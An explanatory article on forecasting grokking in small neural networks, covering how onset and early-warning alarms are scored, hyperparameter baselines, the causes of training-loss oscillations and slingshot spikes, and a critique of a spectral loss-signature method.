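# Predicting grokking from early training signals: loss oscillations and early-warning indicators

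## What is grokking, and how is a prediction of it judged?

Grokking is a late and often abrupt rise in a neural network's accuracy on examples it has never seen, long after it has learned its training examples almost perfectly. For thousands of steps, the network has in effect memorised the training examples and does little better than chance on any others. Then it begins to generalise, with no change in the training procedure. Researchers at OpenAI reported and named the effect in January 2022. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), they discovered it by accident when they left a small network training well past the point at which engineers usually stop. Later in 2022, *Omnigrok* reported the same delay on images, film reviews and molecules, but in a slightly non-standard set-up and in a weaker form. Most attempts at prediction have therefore used the small algorithmic tasks on which the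 effect is strongest.

### The standard experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network to fill in the blanks of a table. One such table is for addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. It has 97 rows and 97 columns, or 9,409 cells. The experimenters trained the network on a fixed share of the cells, picked at random, and tested it on the rest, which many papers call the validation set. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4, and the network must find any structure in the table from the training cells.

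The network was a two-layer transformer, the design also used in language models, with about 400,000 adjustable weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Its training loss measures how badly it predicts the training answers, and is large when it gives the right answers low probability. The test loss is the same quantity on the cells kept back. Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the change. Each step's direction comes from a mini-batch, a random set of training examples. AdamW, a widely used rule for turning these directions into weight changes, adjusts the size of each weight's change to that weight's recent history. It also applies weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights toward zero. For most experiments, Power and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001,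 a weight decay of 1, mini-batches of at most 512 examples and up to 100,000 steps.

Their best-known run learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. The experimenters made this case deliberately extreme, switching weight decay off and raising the step limit tenfold to show how late generalisation can begin. With weight decay on, the delay is usually thousands of steps. In one modular addition run from *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the network memorised half of the table within 300 steps and generalised at about step 7,000.

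The delay before generalisation depends heavily on the set-up. On a table of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training share was around 25–30% of the table, cutting it by one percentage point raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With much larger shares, the delay shrinks and the training and test curves run close together. Generalisation also required a learning rate within a window of about one order of magnitude. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the training budget at any training share up to 95%.

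### Why anyone wants a forecast

The ordinary training curves are of little help during the wait. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) notes that loss and accuracy stay nearly flat, even in runs that eventually grok. The test loss can even rise. In the division run it rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so anyone relying on it would have stopped the run. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) notes that a model with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok, or may never generalise.

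Waiting to see whether a model groks can take a lot of compute. Grokking appears only for some hyperparameters, the settings (learning rate, weight decay and so on) that the experimenter fixes before training. Notsawo and colleagues wanted a test that takes little compute because mapping the good settings requires so many long runs. In a sweep by Kataria (2026), reported in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, 59 of 356 completed runs had not grokked after 150,000 steps, and those 59 alone used nearly nine million steps.

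A forecast can predict whether a run will grok or when it will. Predicting whether it will grok is enough for deciding which runs to stop, while the timing matters for deciding how much more computing time to pay for. A signal that predicts one well may predict the other poorly. Wang and colleagues found that the total size of a network's weights separated grokking runs from the rest almost perfectly when they scored whole runs, but when they used it as a timed alarm, it never went off on their test runs. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how far a network's hidden units had converged on a common pattern. The step at which they converged was only weakly related to the step at which the run grokked, with a rank correlation of 0.18 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

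### When has a run grokked?

Grokking onset is the training step at which test accuracy first reaches a stated threshold. There is no standard threshold or training budget.

| Study | Test accuracy that marks onset | Training budget in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Notsawo and colleagues | 100% | 10,000 in the main comparison |
| Power and colleagues | 99% | 100,000 as a rule, up to 1,000,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 99% | 6,000 |
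| Xu | 98% at three evaluations in a row | 20,000 to 300,000, longer for lower learning rates |
| Kataria | 95% | 150,000 |

Xu requires accuracy to stay above the threshold for three evaluations in a row, which guards against counting brief jumps in runs with high learning rates. The choice of threshold affects which runs are labelled as grokking as well as the date of onset. Kataria counted 301 grokking runs with a threshold of 85%, 297 with 95% and 287 with 99%, so 14 runs count as grokking at 85% but not at 99%. A stricter threshold also sets onset later, which lengthens any warning that came before it.

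Non-grokking is harder to establish than grokking, because it can only mean that a run has not generalised within its training budget. Using settings known to produce grokking, Notsawo and colleagues estimated the onset step t for each training share r by fitting a power law, t = a·r^(−γ) + b. They treated any other run as non-grokking if it had not generalised 1,000 steps after that estimate. For modular addition, with r in percent, the fitted curve gives about 5,600 steps at a share of 30% and about 97,000 at 20%. They state that a run stopped by this rule might still have grokked later.

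An alarm on a run that would have grokked just after the training budget ended is scored as a false alarm. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, therefore separates runs that ran out of time, where the alarm may have been correct, from runs that settled into the wrong structure. He recommends adding runs in which the ability cannot form, for example because the experimenter has removed the part of the data that teaches it, so that any alarm on them is clearly false.

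Whether a network counts as grokked also depends on when it is tested. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, followed 20 runs for 20,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and found that some networks lost their test accuracy again. At a weight decay of 1, three of five networks kept their accuracy.

### Scoring an alarm

Most of the proposed signals work as alarms that fire when some number tracked during training crosses a threshold. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and grokking onset, and lead fraction is the lead time divided by the onset step. In one run from Golwala's *ILDR* (2026), an alarm based on how well the network separates its answer classes fired at step 4,000 and onset came at step 5,000, so the lead time was 1,000 steps and the lead fraction was 20%. The fraction is useful when runs differ greatly in speed.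 Xu's runs on one language task grokked anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000, so a 1,000-step warning would be a lead fraction of about 59% in the fastest run and 0.9% in the slowest.

A positive lead time proves little by itself. In Sivasankar's experiments, memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked. An alarm that fired whenever training accuracy reached 99% would thus have caught every one of them with plenty of warning, and it would have been worthless, since networks that never grok memorise their training data as well. What exposes such an alarm is its behaviour on the other runs, so lead time has to be read together with two rates:

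- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of grokking runs on which the alarm fires.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-grokking runs on which it fires.

Studies score alarms differently. Some count an alarm toward the TPR only if it comes before onset. Wang and colleagues average lead time over correct alarms only, which leaves out missed runs, whereas Howe gives an alarm after the event a score of zero. Howe also asks that researchers choose the alarm threshold on one set of runs and score it on another, with an FPR of at most 5% and at least five non-grokking runs in each set. That minimum is low, because one false alarm in five runs makes the FPR 20%.

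Lowering the threshold of an alarm catches more grokking runs but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher on the signal than a randomly chosen non-grokking run. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) used ROC curves to examine warning signs of abrupt shifts in natural systems and found that an FPR of 5% often went with a TPR of only 5%, which is no better than chance. The AUROC doesn't measure how early a signal appears, so a signal can have a high AUROC and give no advance warning. It also averages over thresholds that nobody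 would choose in practice.

None of these numbers answers the question that a user would actually ask: given that the alarm has fired, how likely is this run to grok? That is the precision, the share of alarms that grokking follows, and it depends on how common grokking is among the runs. If g is the share of runs that grok, then

precision = (TPR × g) / (TPR × g + FPR × (1 − g)).

Suppose we apply an alarm with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 to 100 runs. If 20 of them grok, the alarm fires on average on 18 of those and 8 of the other 80, so its precision is 18/26, or about 69%. If only 5 grok, it fires on average on 4.5 of those and 9.5 of the other 95, and precision falls to about 32%, even though the TPR and FPR are the same.

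Shifts of this size are ordinary in grokking experiments, so a precision figure means little without the share of runs that grokked. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network of 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10 and found that 20% of runs grokked with no weight decay, 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. At 0.1 the imaginary alarm would have a precision of about 99%, but a rule that always predicts grokking would already be right 90% of the time. At 1.0 every alarm would be false.

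### The guess from the hyperparameters

The same figures show that much about grokking can be predicted before training starts. Any proposed signal should therefore predict it better than the hyperparameters alone, which can be good predictors in a sweep over many settings.

Weight decay is a strong predictor of whether a run groks. In 210 runs of modular addition, Verma found that the share of runs that grokked went from near zero below a weight decay of about 0.016 to roughly 100% by 0.1. Across four arithmetic operations, it rose from 7 of 40 runs at a weight decay of 0.003 to all 40 at 0.07. A signal that only tracks weight decay would therefore get a high AUROC on a collection of runs like these without adding any information. Verma also trained a classifier to predict the long-run outcome from a run's settings and measurements at epoch 1,000. Weight decay was the most important input,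 and the AUROC on new runs was about 0.80, below the 0.85 threshold Verma had set in advance for counting it as a predictor.

On when a run groks, Kataria's sweep gives the most explicit baseline. It covered 384 combinations of settings for multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of layers, simpler than transformers) on modular addition and division. The onset step T of the 297 runs that grokked roughly followed

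T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width of the network, D the training share, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training share cuts the wait to about a quarter, while doubling the width hardly changes it. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T, or 82% with terms for interactions between the settings. When Kataria left out all runs with one value of a setting and predicted them from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, so a run due at step 10,000 would typically get a forecast of around 6,700 or 15,000. One guess in ten was off by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4 or more. A signal that hopes to say when has to be more accurate than that, and preferably on runs that played no part in its design.

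Such a baseline does not transfer well between setups. The weight decay at which grokking becomes common was about 0.016 in Verma's transformers and about 1.0 in Kataria's perceptrons, yet the network of 12,000 parameters never grokked at 1.0. Anyone with a new task would have to run a sweep to get a formula, so an early signal that predicted only as well as the formula could still be useful if it made the sweep unnecessary. Within an existing sweep, the comparison is fair, and a signal can fail to beat the baseline. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested a predictor built from the measured speeds of memorisation and generalisation against a model that used only the prime and the weight decay. In the weight-decay sweep, which yielded only 19 usable cases, the predictor added no detectable improvement (p = 0.504).

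When runs differ only in random seed, a guess from the hyperparameters is the same for every run, as Howe notes, so anything that distinguishes one run from another is new information. The room for improvement over that guess can be small. Golwala trained eight networks with identical settings, and they grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900. Guessing the mean, step 5,100, for every network would have missed by 350 steps on average.

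## Why does the training loss oscillate, and does grokking need the oscillations?

After memorisation, the training loss looks flat on a chart of the whole run, but up close it often oscillates, and in some runs it spikes repeatedly. Notsawo and colleagues proposed forecasting grokking from oscillations in the first few hundred steps. How far to trust this signal depends on what causes the oscillations, and there are two possible mechanisms. Optimiser steps that are too large for the curvature of the loss can cause oscillations at any stage of training. Rounding errors can cause spikes late in training, once the network predicts the training answers with extremely high confidence.

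### Steps that overshoot

Picture the loss L as the height of a landscape in which every position is one setting of the network's weights. The gradient G is the slope at the current position and points uphill. In an idealised version of training, the weights slide downhill continuously, at a speed equal to the gradient. The loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = −‖G‖²,

which is minus the squared length of the gradient. A square is never negative, so the loss can fall or stand still but never rise, and it cannot oscillate without rising.

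Real training moves in jumps. A jump of −ηG, where η is the learning rate, changes the loss by approximately

−η‖G‖² + ½η² GᵀHG.

The first term is the continuous result. The second corrects for the slope changing along the way. It contains the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the gradient points along a direction of curvature λ, the second term equals ½η²λ‖G‖², which is larger in magnitude than the first once λ exceeds 2/η. The jump then carries the weights across the valley to a point higher than where they started.

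A valley with a single weight x and a loss of ½λx² shows this exactly, because each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With a curvature of 10, the critical learning rate is 0.2. Starting from x = 1:

| Learning rate | Multiplier | x at steps 0 to 3 | Loss at steps 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 5, 1.25, 0.31, 0.08 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 5, 1.25, 0.31, 0.08 |
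| 0.20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | 5, 6.05, 7.32, 8.86 |

At a learning rate of 0.15 the weight jumps from side to side, but the loss falls just as fast as at 0.05, so the loss curve doesn't show the zigzag. Above 0.2 the loss grows without limit. Plain gradient descent in a valley of fixed curvature therefore never produces a loss that rises and then falls again. For that to happen, either the curvature must change during training or the optimiser must use momentum, which averages recent gradients and can carry the weight past the bottom of the valley.

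Momentum also raises the critical curvature. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) gives it as 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η), where β is the weight on past gradients in momentum's running average. At the usual β of 0.9, this is 38/η instead of 2/η. For Adam, from which AdamW derives, the relevant curvature is rescaled, because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

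*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) measured how the curvature of the loss changes as neural networks train by full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, tended to rise (an effect called progressive sharpening) until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then hovered there, at the edge of stability, while the loss oscillated over short periods but fell over longer ones. The learning rate therefore largely determines how sharp the loss landscape around the network becomes, with a sharpness of about 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001.

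*Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains why training does not diverge at this point. As the oscillation across the valley grows, it pushes the weights toward flatter regions. The sharpness then drops below 2/η, and the oscillation shrinks until the sharpness has risen again. The analysis assumes progressive sharpening and does not explain its cause.

The oscillation appears only some time after the sharpness crosses the threshold. Below the threshold, any deviation shrinks with every step, so it has to regrow before the oscillation is visible. Itin calculates that, with a momentum of 0.9 and a sharpness that climbs slowly from half the threshold, the deviation regains its starting size only when the sharpness is 8% above the threshold, unless noise has sustained it.

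Notsawo and colleagues used the full training set at every step, so the oscillations in their runs cannot come from the random choice of mini-batches. They attribute the oscillations to the shape of the loss landscape and cite the 2/η condition.

### The slingshot

*The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) described a larger and slower oscillation that begins after memorisation. Its main example is close to the best-known run of Power and colleagues, on division without weight decay.

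1. The network fits its training examples almost perfectly by about step 300. The loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident, and the weights of its last layer, which turn internal features into a score for each answer, grow rapidly. The features themselves barely change.
2. The network suddenly gets some training examples wrong and the loss spikes. The curvature along the direction of the update peaks at the same moment.
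3. The last-layer weights stop growing, the loss fluctuates wildly and the features change quickly.
4. Training settles, and the last-layer weights begin to grow again.

Test accuracy typically jumps at the turn from growth to plateau.

Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots on all 18 algorithmic data sets in one of their appendices, and on small photographs. Slingshots appeared in transformers, convolutional networks and even networks with purely linear layers. They depended on the optimiser, appearing with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide steps by the recent size of the gradients, but not with Adagrad or stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum. A transformer trained by gradient descent with momentum for 1.5 million steps, at each of three learning rates, showed neither slingshots nor generalisation.

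Their central claim is that without weight decay or another explicit constraint, grokking happens almost only at the onset of slingshots. The main evidence comes from varying ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the gradient size before dividing the gradient by the sum. This division enlarges tiny gradients, and ε limits how much. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate η of 0.001, the factor that multiplies the gradient can reach 100,000. For a simplified Adam on a quadratic loss, convergence is guaranteed only for curvatures below 2ε/η, which is 0.00002 at these settings, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent. Raising ε should therefore remove the slingshots. At an ε of 10⁻⁵ they were gone, and the network had still not generalised after 500,000 steps.

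The experiment has a weakness, because ε affects every step, not only those at the spikes. A large ε nearly stops the weights from moving when gradients are tiny, and this, rather than the lack of spikes, may be why the network failed to generalise.

The same paper contains a counterexample to a strict reading of the claim. When Thilak and colleagues fixed the lengths of the last layer's weights and input features and tuned the scale of the scores, the network learned division stably and still generalised late, without weight decay. They suggest that preventing the weights from growing without limit may matter most.

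### Grokking with weight decay

Most grokking experiments use weight decay to limit the size of the weights. Thilak and colleagues report in their appendix that stronger weight decay eliminated the slingshot cycle and made the model generalise earlier, although the loss curves stayed unstable.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the internal workings of a small transformer as it learned addition modulo 113 with weight decay. It memorised its training examples by epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs it built a general method for addition, while the training and test losses both stayed flat. The test loss dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. The total size of the weights fell throughout both of these later phases, whereas in a slingshot the last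 layer grows before the training loss jumps. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks did not grok.

Itin tested whether spikes matter, using the same kind of transformer and task, with 30% of the table for training and 50,000 steps. He compared AdamW with four variants that limit or damp the updates, using three random seeds for each. With a weight decay of 1, all 15 runs grokked, between steps 11,400 and 21,900. Clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, cut the median height of the largest loss spike from 0.57 to 0.14. Median onset moved from step 14,600 to step 18,400, a difference within the spread between seeds. Runs with larger spikes before onset tended to grok later (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.06), though a longer wait also leaves more time for a large spike to occur. Clipping did not eliminate the spikes, and three seeds are too few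 to rule out a modest delay.

### Rounding errors

Work from 2025 and 2026 traces slingshots to how computers calculate the loss. A network gives each possible answer a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Standard 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score leads the others by about 16, their exponentials are too small to change the sum. The computer then records a probability of exactly 1 for the right answer, a loss of exactly 0 and no gradient for that answer's score.

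Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this "softmax collapse" and argued that it explains why grokking so often seems to need weight decay. After memorisation, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up all the scores, which doesn't change the answers but leads to collapse. They trained multilayer perceptrons without weight decay on different shares of the addition table. Generalisation stopped when collapse set in, and it stopped sooner with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers. With 40% of the table for training, collapse came before test accuracy had changed.

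They then replaced softmax with StableMax, a function that grows linearly instead of exponentially for positive scores. The same perceptrons grokked on that 40% without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. Grokking therefore does not require weights to shrink. Prieto and colleagues left open how collapse relates to slingshots.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) links collapse to slingshots. Networks without weight decay stopped slingshotting when the scores and the loss were switched to 64-bit numbers and everything else stayed at 32. In the paper's account, collapse removes the gradient of the right answer but leaves the tiny gradients of the wrong ones. The gradients no longer cancel out, so the last layer's weights and the features that feed it drift in opposite directions, each speeding up the other. Eventually the lead of a few examples drops below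 16 and their gradients return.

When the gradients return, Adam takes much larger steps because its record of recent gradients has shrunk to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the returning gradient is about 40 times larger. Liu and colleagues calculate that the resulting step moves a weight by about 0.0004, compared with about 0.00001 just before, and they measured the same value at the spike. So many weights change this much at once that the network's accuracy drops to chance.

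Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the loss to preserve the small terms, and the slingshots disappeared. On addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, the model grokked faster with the corrected loss on all five seeds and reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% with the standard loss.

They also explain why slingshots can occur despite weight decay, which Liu and colleagues expected to keep the lead small enough to prevent them. Under weight decay, the lead settles near log(1/ε), or 18.4 at the default ε. This is just above the point where 32-bit rounding sets in, which they put at 16.6. Raising ε to 10⁻⁷ lowers the lead to 16.1, and training settles without spikes.

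The results of the two studies differ on whether the spikes help. Liu and colleagues found that in modular division without weight decay, test accuracy rose a step with every spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the spikes help the network find better solutions. On a² + b² modulo 97, also without weight decay, Barron and colleagues saw a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while a network with the corrected loss reached 85%. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to a layer that rescales the features before the output. In a network with such a layer, each spike enlarges the weights, which makes later steps relatively smaller, like an unintended cut in the learning rate.

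Slingshots and the edge of stability can appear in the same run. Liu and colleagues trained a narrow network whose loss oscillated early and spiked late. Using 64-bit numbers removed the late spikes but not the early oscillations, which occurred while the sharpness was high.

### Cause, symptom or by-product?

Notsawo and colleagues measured the loss landscape before the rounding account appeared. They tracked the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which give the greatest and least curvature of the loss. Between slingshots, the gradient was almost zero, the smallest eigenvalue stayed near zero and the largest was high, as on the floor of a steep-sided valley. At a slingshot, the largest eigenvalue changed sharply and the smallest became negative. They concluded that the network was crossing the valley walls to escape a poor solution.

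Measurements of this kind cannot establish whether high curvature triggers the spike or the spike moves the weights into a region of high curvature. Liu and colleagues prove that without weight decay, all the curvature fades as the network becomes certain of its answers, so eventually none of it exceeds 2/η. This proof does not apply to the experiments by Notsawo and colleagues, who used a weight decay of 1, which prevents complete certainty. The raw eigenvalues do not show whether the curvature exceeded the threshold either, because the threshold for AdamW applies to rescaled curvature.

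Notsawo and colleagues also clipped the gradients. As they lowered the clipping limit, the spikes shrank and generalisation was delayed but still occurred. Very small learning rates had the same two effects. Both changes also slow ordinary training, so neither result shows that the spikes sped up generalisation. In the continuous-time approximation, when the gradient norm ‖G‖ exceeds the limit c, clipping reduces the rate at which the loss falls from ‖G‖² to c‖G‖.

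Barron's corrected loss removed the spikes and sped up grokking. Together with the evidence above, this indicates that the late spikes are a by-product of rounding in runs with weight decay. In some networks without weight decay, the spikes may cause generalisation, though by accident.

Late loss spikes would predict grokking poorly across a mixed set of runs. Itin trained 15 networks without weight decay, and none grokked within 50,000 steps. Their largest losses after memorisation ranged from 0.10 to 546, compared with 0.02 to 0.71 in the 15 runs that grokked. Scoring all 30 runs by this number gives an AUROC of about 0.16, so a large spike was evidence against grokking in these runs. The comparison is crude because every run that grokked used weight decay and none of the others did, and because the slingshot runs of Thilak and colleagues needed more than 50,000 steps to generalise.

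Oscillations in the first few hundred steps probably have a different cause, because a network that is still memorising does not yet favour the correct answer by enough for rounding errors to matter. They are more likely to come from a learning rate that is high for the local curvature. They could carry information about the loss landscape ahead, but they also reflect the learning rate, which the experimenter knows before training starts.

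## Can the first few hundred steps of the loss show whether a model will grok?

Notsawo and colleagues claim that if the training loss of a small transformer oscillates in a certain way early on, one can expect the network to grok, provided training continues for long enough. They took the signal from the first 400 steps of 10,000-step runs, so a user could in principle drop unpromising settings after 4% of the compute. Their example run generalised near step 7,000, so a forecast at step 400 would have had a lead time of about 6,600 steps and a lead fraction of about 94%.

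That run had finished memorising before step 300. The 400-step window covers all of memorisation and only about 100 steps of the long wait that follows, so the signal mostly reflects the period when the loss is still falling.

Research outside grokking gives the idea some support. Notsawo and colleagues place their signal among the optimisation-based measures of generalisation, such as training speed, which need only the training data and a few epochs. They cite a large 2019 comparison, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. In their reading, it suggests that a difficult start to training is associated with better final generalisation, while the course of the loss after it has reached a low value does not help predict generalisation.

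### From a loss curve to one number

The method treats the loss as an engineer would treat a sound recording:

1. Record the training loss L(t) at each of the first 400 steps.
2. Remove the trend, meaning the overall fall of the loss, so that only the wobble around it remains.
3. Take the Fourier transform, which rewrites the curve as a sum of sine waves and gives the strength of each frequency.
4. Square the strengths and add them up. The total is the energy of the oscillation.

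Notsawo and colleagues call the result a spectral signature. If the last step sums over every frequency, the Fourier transform is unnecessary, because by Parseval's theorem the total equals, up to a constant, the sum of the curve's squared values. The transform matters only when the experimenter uses it to exclude some frequencies, so what the number measures depends largely on the choice of filter.

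The signature is based on three quantities that Hjorth (1970) introduced in *EEG analysis based on time domain properties* to describe brain waves recorded from the scalp. In the table, L′ is the slope of the loss curve, and the last column gives each quantity's value for a pure sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω.

| Parameter | Definition | What it measures | Pure sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
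| Activity | var(L) | Size of the fluctuations | A²/2 |
| Mobility | √(var(L′) / var(L)) | Typical frequency | ω |
| Complexity | mobility(L′) / mobility(L) | Departure from a pure sine wave | 1 |

Activity is just the variance. *Complexity Analysis of Skin Nerve Activity* applies Hjorth's parameters to nerve signals but leaves out activity because it already uses the standard deviation. Notsawo and colleagues used activity for their results. Their blog post on the work describes a strong correlation between generalisation and the "frequency of oscillations", but activity measures the size of the oscillations, not their frequency.

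### The link to gradients and curvature

All three parameters can be written in terms of the moments of the spectrum,

mₙ = ∫ ωⁿ |F(ω)|² dω,

where F is the Fourier transform of the loss. Activity is m₀ and mobility is √(m₂/m₀). The higher moments weight fast oscillations more heavily, because differentiating a sine wave multiplies it by its frequency. So m₂ is the energy of the slope of the loss and m₄ is the energy of the slope's own rate of change.

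This is how Notsawo and colleagues connect the loss curve to the landscape. In the idealised, continuous version of training, the loss falls at the rate ‖G‖². The energy of the slope is then

m₂ = ∫ ‖G‖⁴ dt.

Differentiating once more brings in the curvature. The weights move at the rate −G, so the gradient changes at the rate −HG, where H is the Hessian, and the second derivative of the loss is 2GᵀHG. Hence

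m₄ = 4 ∫ (GᵀHG)² dt.

If these identities held in practice, the Hessian's effect along the path of training could be calculated from 400 loss values, even for a network with 400,000 weights, whose Hessian has 160 billion entries.

However, the identities hold only for continuous training, in which the loss never rises. They describe the smooth fall of the loss, which step 2 removes, and they fail when real steps overshoot and the loss oscillates. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, also doesn't follow the gradient exactly. The derivation motivates the method, but it does not show that the energy of an oscillation measures curvature.

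### Two things the paper leaves unclear

The paper defines complexity as √(m₄/m₂), which is the mobility of the slope. Hjorth divides this by the mobility of the signal. Without that division, the number no longer measures a curve's resemblance to a sine wave, which is what Notsawo and colleagues say it indicates. Sine waves with periods of 20 and 5 steps score 0.31 and 1.26 on their formula, but both score 1 on Hjorth's. This error doesn't affect the main experiment, which relies on activity.

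A more serious problem is that Notsawo and colleagues describe removing the slow components of the loss with a "low-pass" filter, which keeps slow components and removes fast ones. The blog post likewise describes the signature as the amplitude of the low-frequency components of the loss curve. They may have smoothed the curve with a low-pass filter and then subtracted the smoothed version, which would leave the fast part, as intended. Or "low" may only mean slow compared with the jitter from one step to the next. But if they kept the output of a low-pass filter, their measure mostly reflects how the loss fell.

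A made-up loss curve shows how much hangs on this. Let

L(t) = 0.5·exp(−t/100) + 0.02·sin(2πt/20)

over 400 steps. The loss starts at 0.5 and decays smoothly, with a small ripple that repeats every 20 steps. The ripple has a variance of 0.02²/2 = 0.0002. The decay alone has a variance of about 0.016, some 80 times more. The activity of the unfiltered curve is therefore almost entirely a measure of the decay, and it reacts to changes in the curve accordingly:

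| Change to the curve | Effect on activity | Effect on mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple twice as large | up about 5% | up about 90% |
| Decay twice as fast | down about 26% | up about 25% |

Faster memorisation would therefore change the activity of the unfiltered loss five times as much as doubling the strength of the oscillations would, and in the opposite direction. Mobility works better than activity on the unfiltered loss, because the oscillations have a much steeper slope than the decay.

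Hjorth's parameters suit brain waves because a brain wave fluctuates around a fairly steady level, so its variance measures the size of its fluctuations. A loss curve has no such level during memorisation. The example also understates the problem, because a network that gives equal probability to all 97 answers has a loss of log 97, or about 4.6. If the same decay started at that loss, its variance would be nearly 7,000 times that of the ripple.

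Using a high-pass filter instead helps but does not solve the problem. The Fourier transform treats the 400 steps as one cycle of a repeating signal. Since the curve ends far below where it began, the repeated signal has a jump at every join, and a jump contains all frequencies. In the example, removing all frequencies below 10 cycles per window still leaves about 0.0013 of the decay's variance, more than six times the ripple's variance.

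Subtracting a fitted trend first avoids the cliff, but the fit has to be good. A fitted curve that is typically off by 0.014, about 3% of the starting loss, adds as much energy as the ripple. In real training, the loss during memorisation seldom follows a neat exponential, so some of this error is hard to avoid.

### The heatmaps

Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on two tasks from the original grokking experiments, addition modulo 97 and multiplication in S5. Multiplication in S5 means combining two rearrangements of five objects into a third. There are 120 such rearrangements, so the full table has 14,400 cells.

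For several shares of the data used for training, they trained a network for 10,000 steps at each point on a grid of learning rates and weight decays. They then drew two heatmaps over this grid, one of the validation accuracy at the end of training and one of the energy of the training loss over the first 400 steps. The two maps look alike. The paper also includes scatter plots of accuracy against normalised activity.

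This likeness is the only evidence that the signature forecasts grokking. Notsawo and colleagues report a strong correlation but give no coefficient. They set no threshold above which the signature counts as an alarm, and so tested none on a separate set of runs. Without a threshold, the experiment has no true-positive or false-positive rate, and readers cannot work out from the published results how many runs the method would have classified correctly.

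Two smooth maps over the same two settings often look alike, since each consists of a few large patches that can be arranged in only so many ways. Some of the agreement may also be trivial. In a corner of the grid where a network learns nothing, its loss stays flat and its accuracy stays at chance, so both maps show low values. That forecast would be correct but useless, because the training accuracy already shows the same thing.

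Notsawo and colleagues' own comments on the maps are in some tension with their headline claim. They found the best generalisation at small learning rates and small weight decay. They add that large learning rates may increase oscillations without leading to grokking, and that the effect need not be visible in the early stages. A run with strong oscillations and no grokking would be a false alarm. They also argue that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative, since the signature does not measure the network's capacity. That is reasonable for a correlation, but an early-warning indicator needs one direction, chosen before anyone looks at the outcome.

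The fixed window also makes it hard to compare runs with different learning rates. At a high learning rate, 400 steps may cover all of memorisation and part of the plateau, while at a low one the network may still be memorising when the window ends. The energies of the two runs would then come from different phases of training.

### What the maps count as grokking

The upper map records whether a network had generalised by step 10,000, which differs from whether it grokked. In their blog post, Notsawo and colleagues say that everyone may choose their own threshold for how late generalisation must come to count as grokking, but the maps use no such threshold. A network that generalised at step 600, soon after memorisation, counts the same as one that generalised at step 9,000. Large training shares make early generalisation common, so some of the successes on the map are probably ordinary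 learning.

Slow runs create the opposite error. According to the paper's fitted curve for modular addition, a network trained on less than about 27% of the addition table would need more than 10,000 steps to grok, even at settings known to produce grokking, so it appears on the map as a failure.

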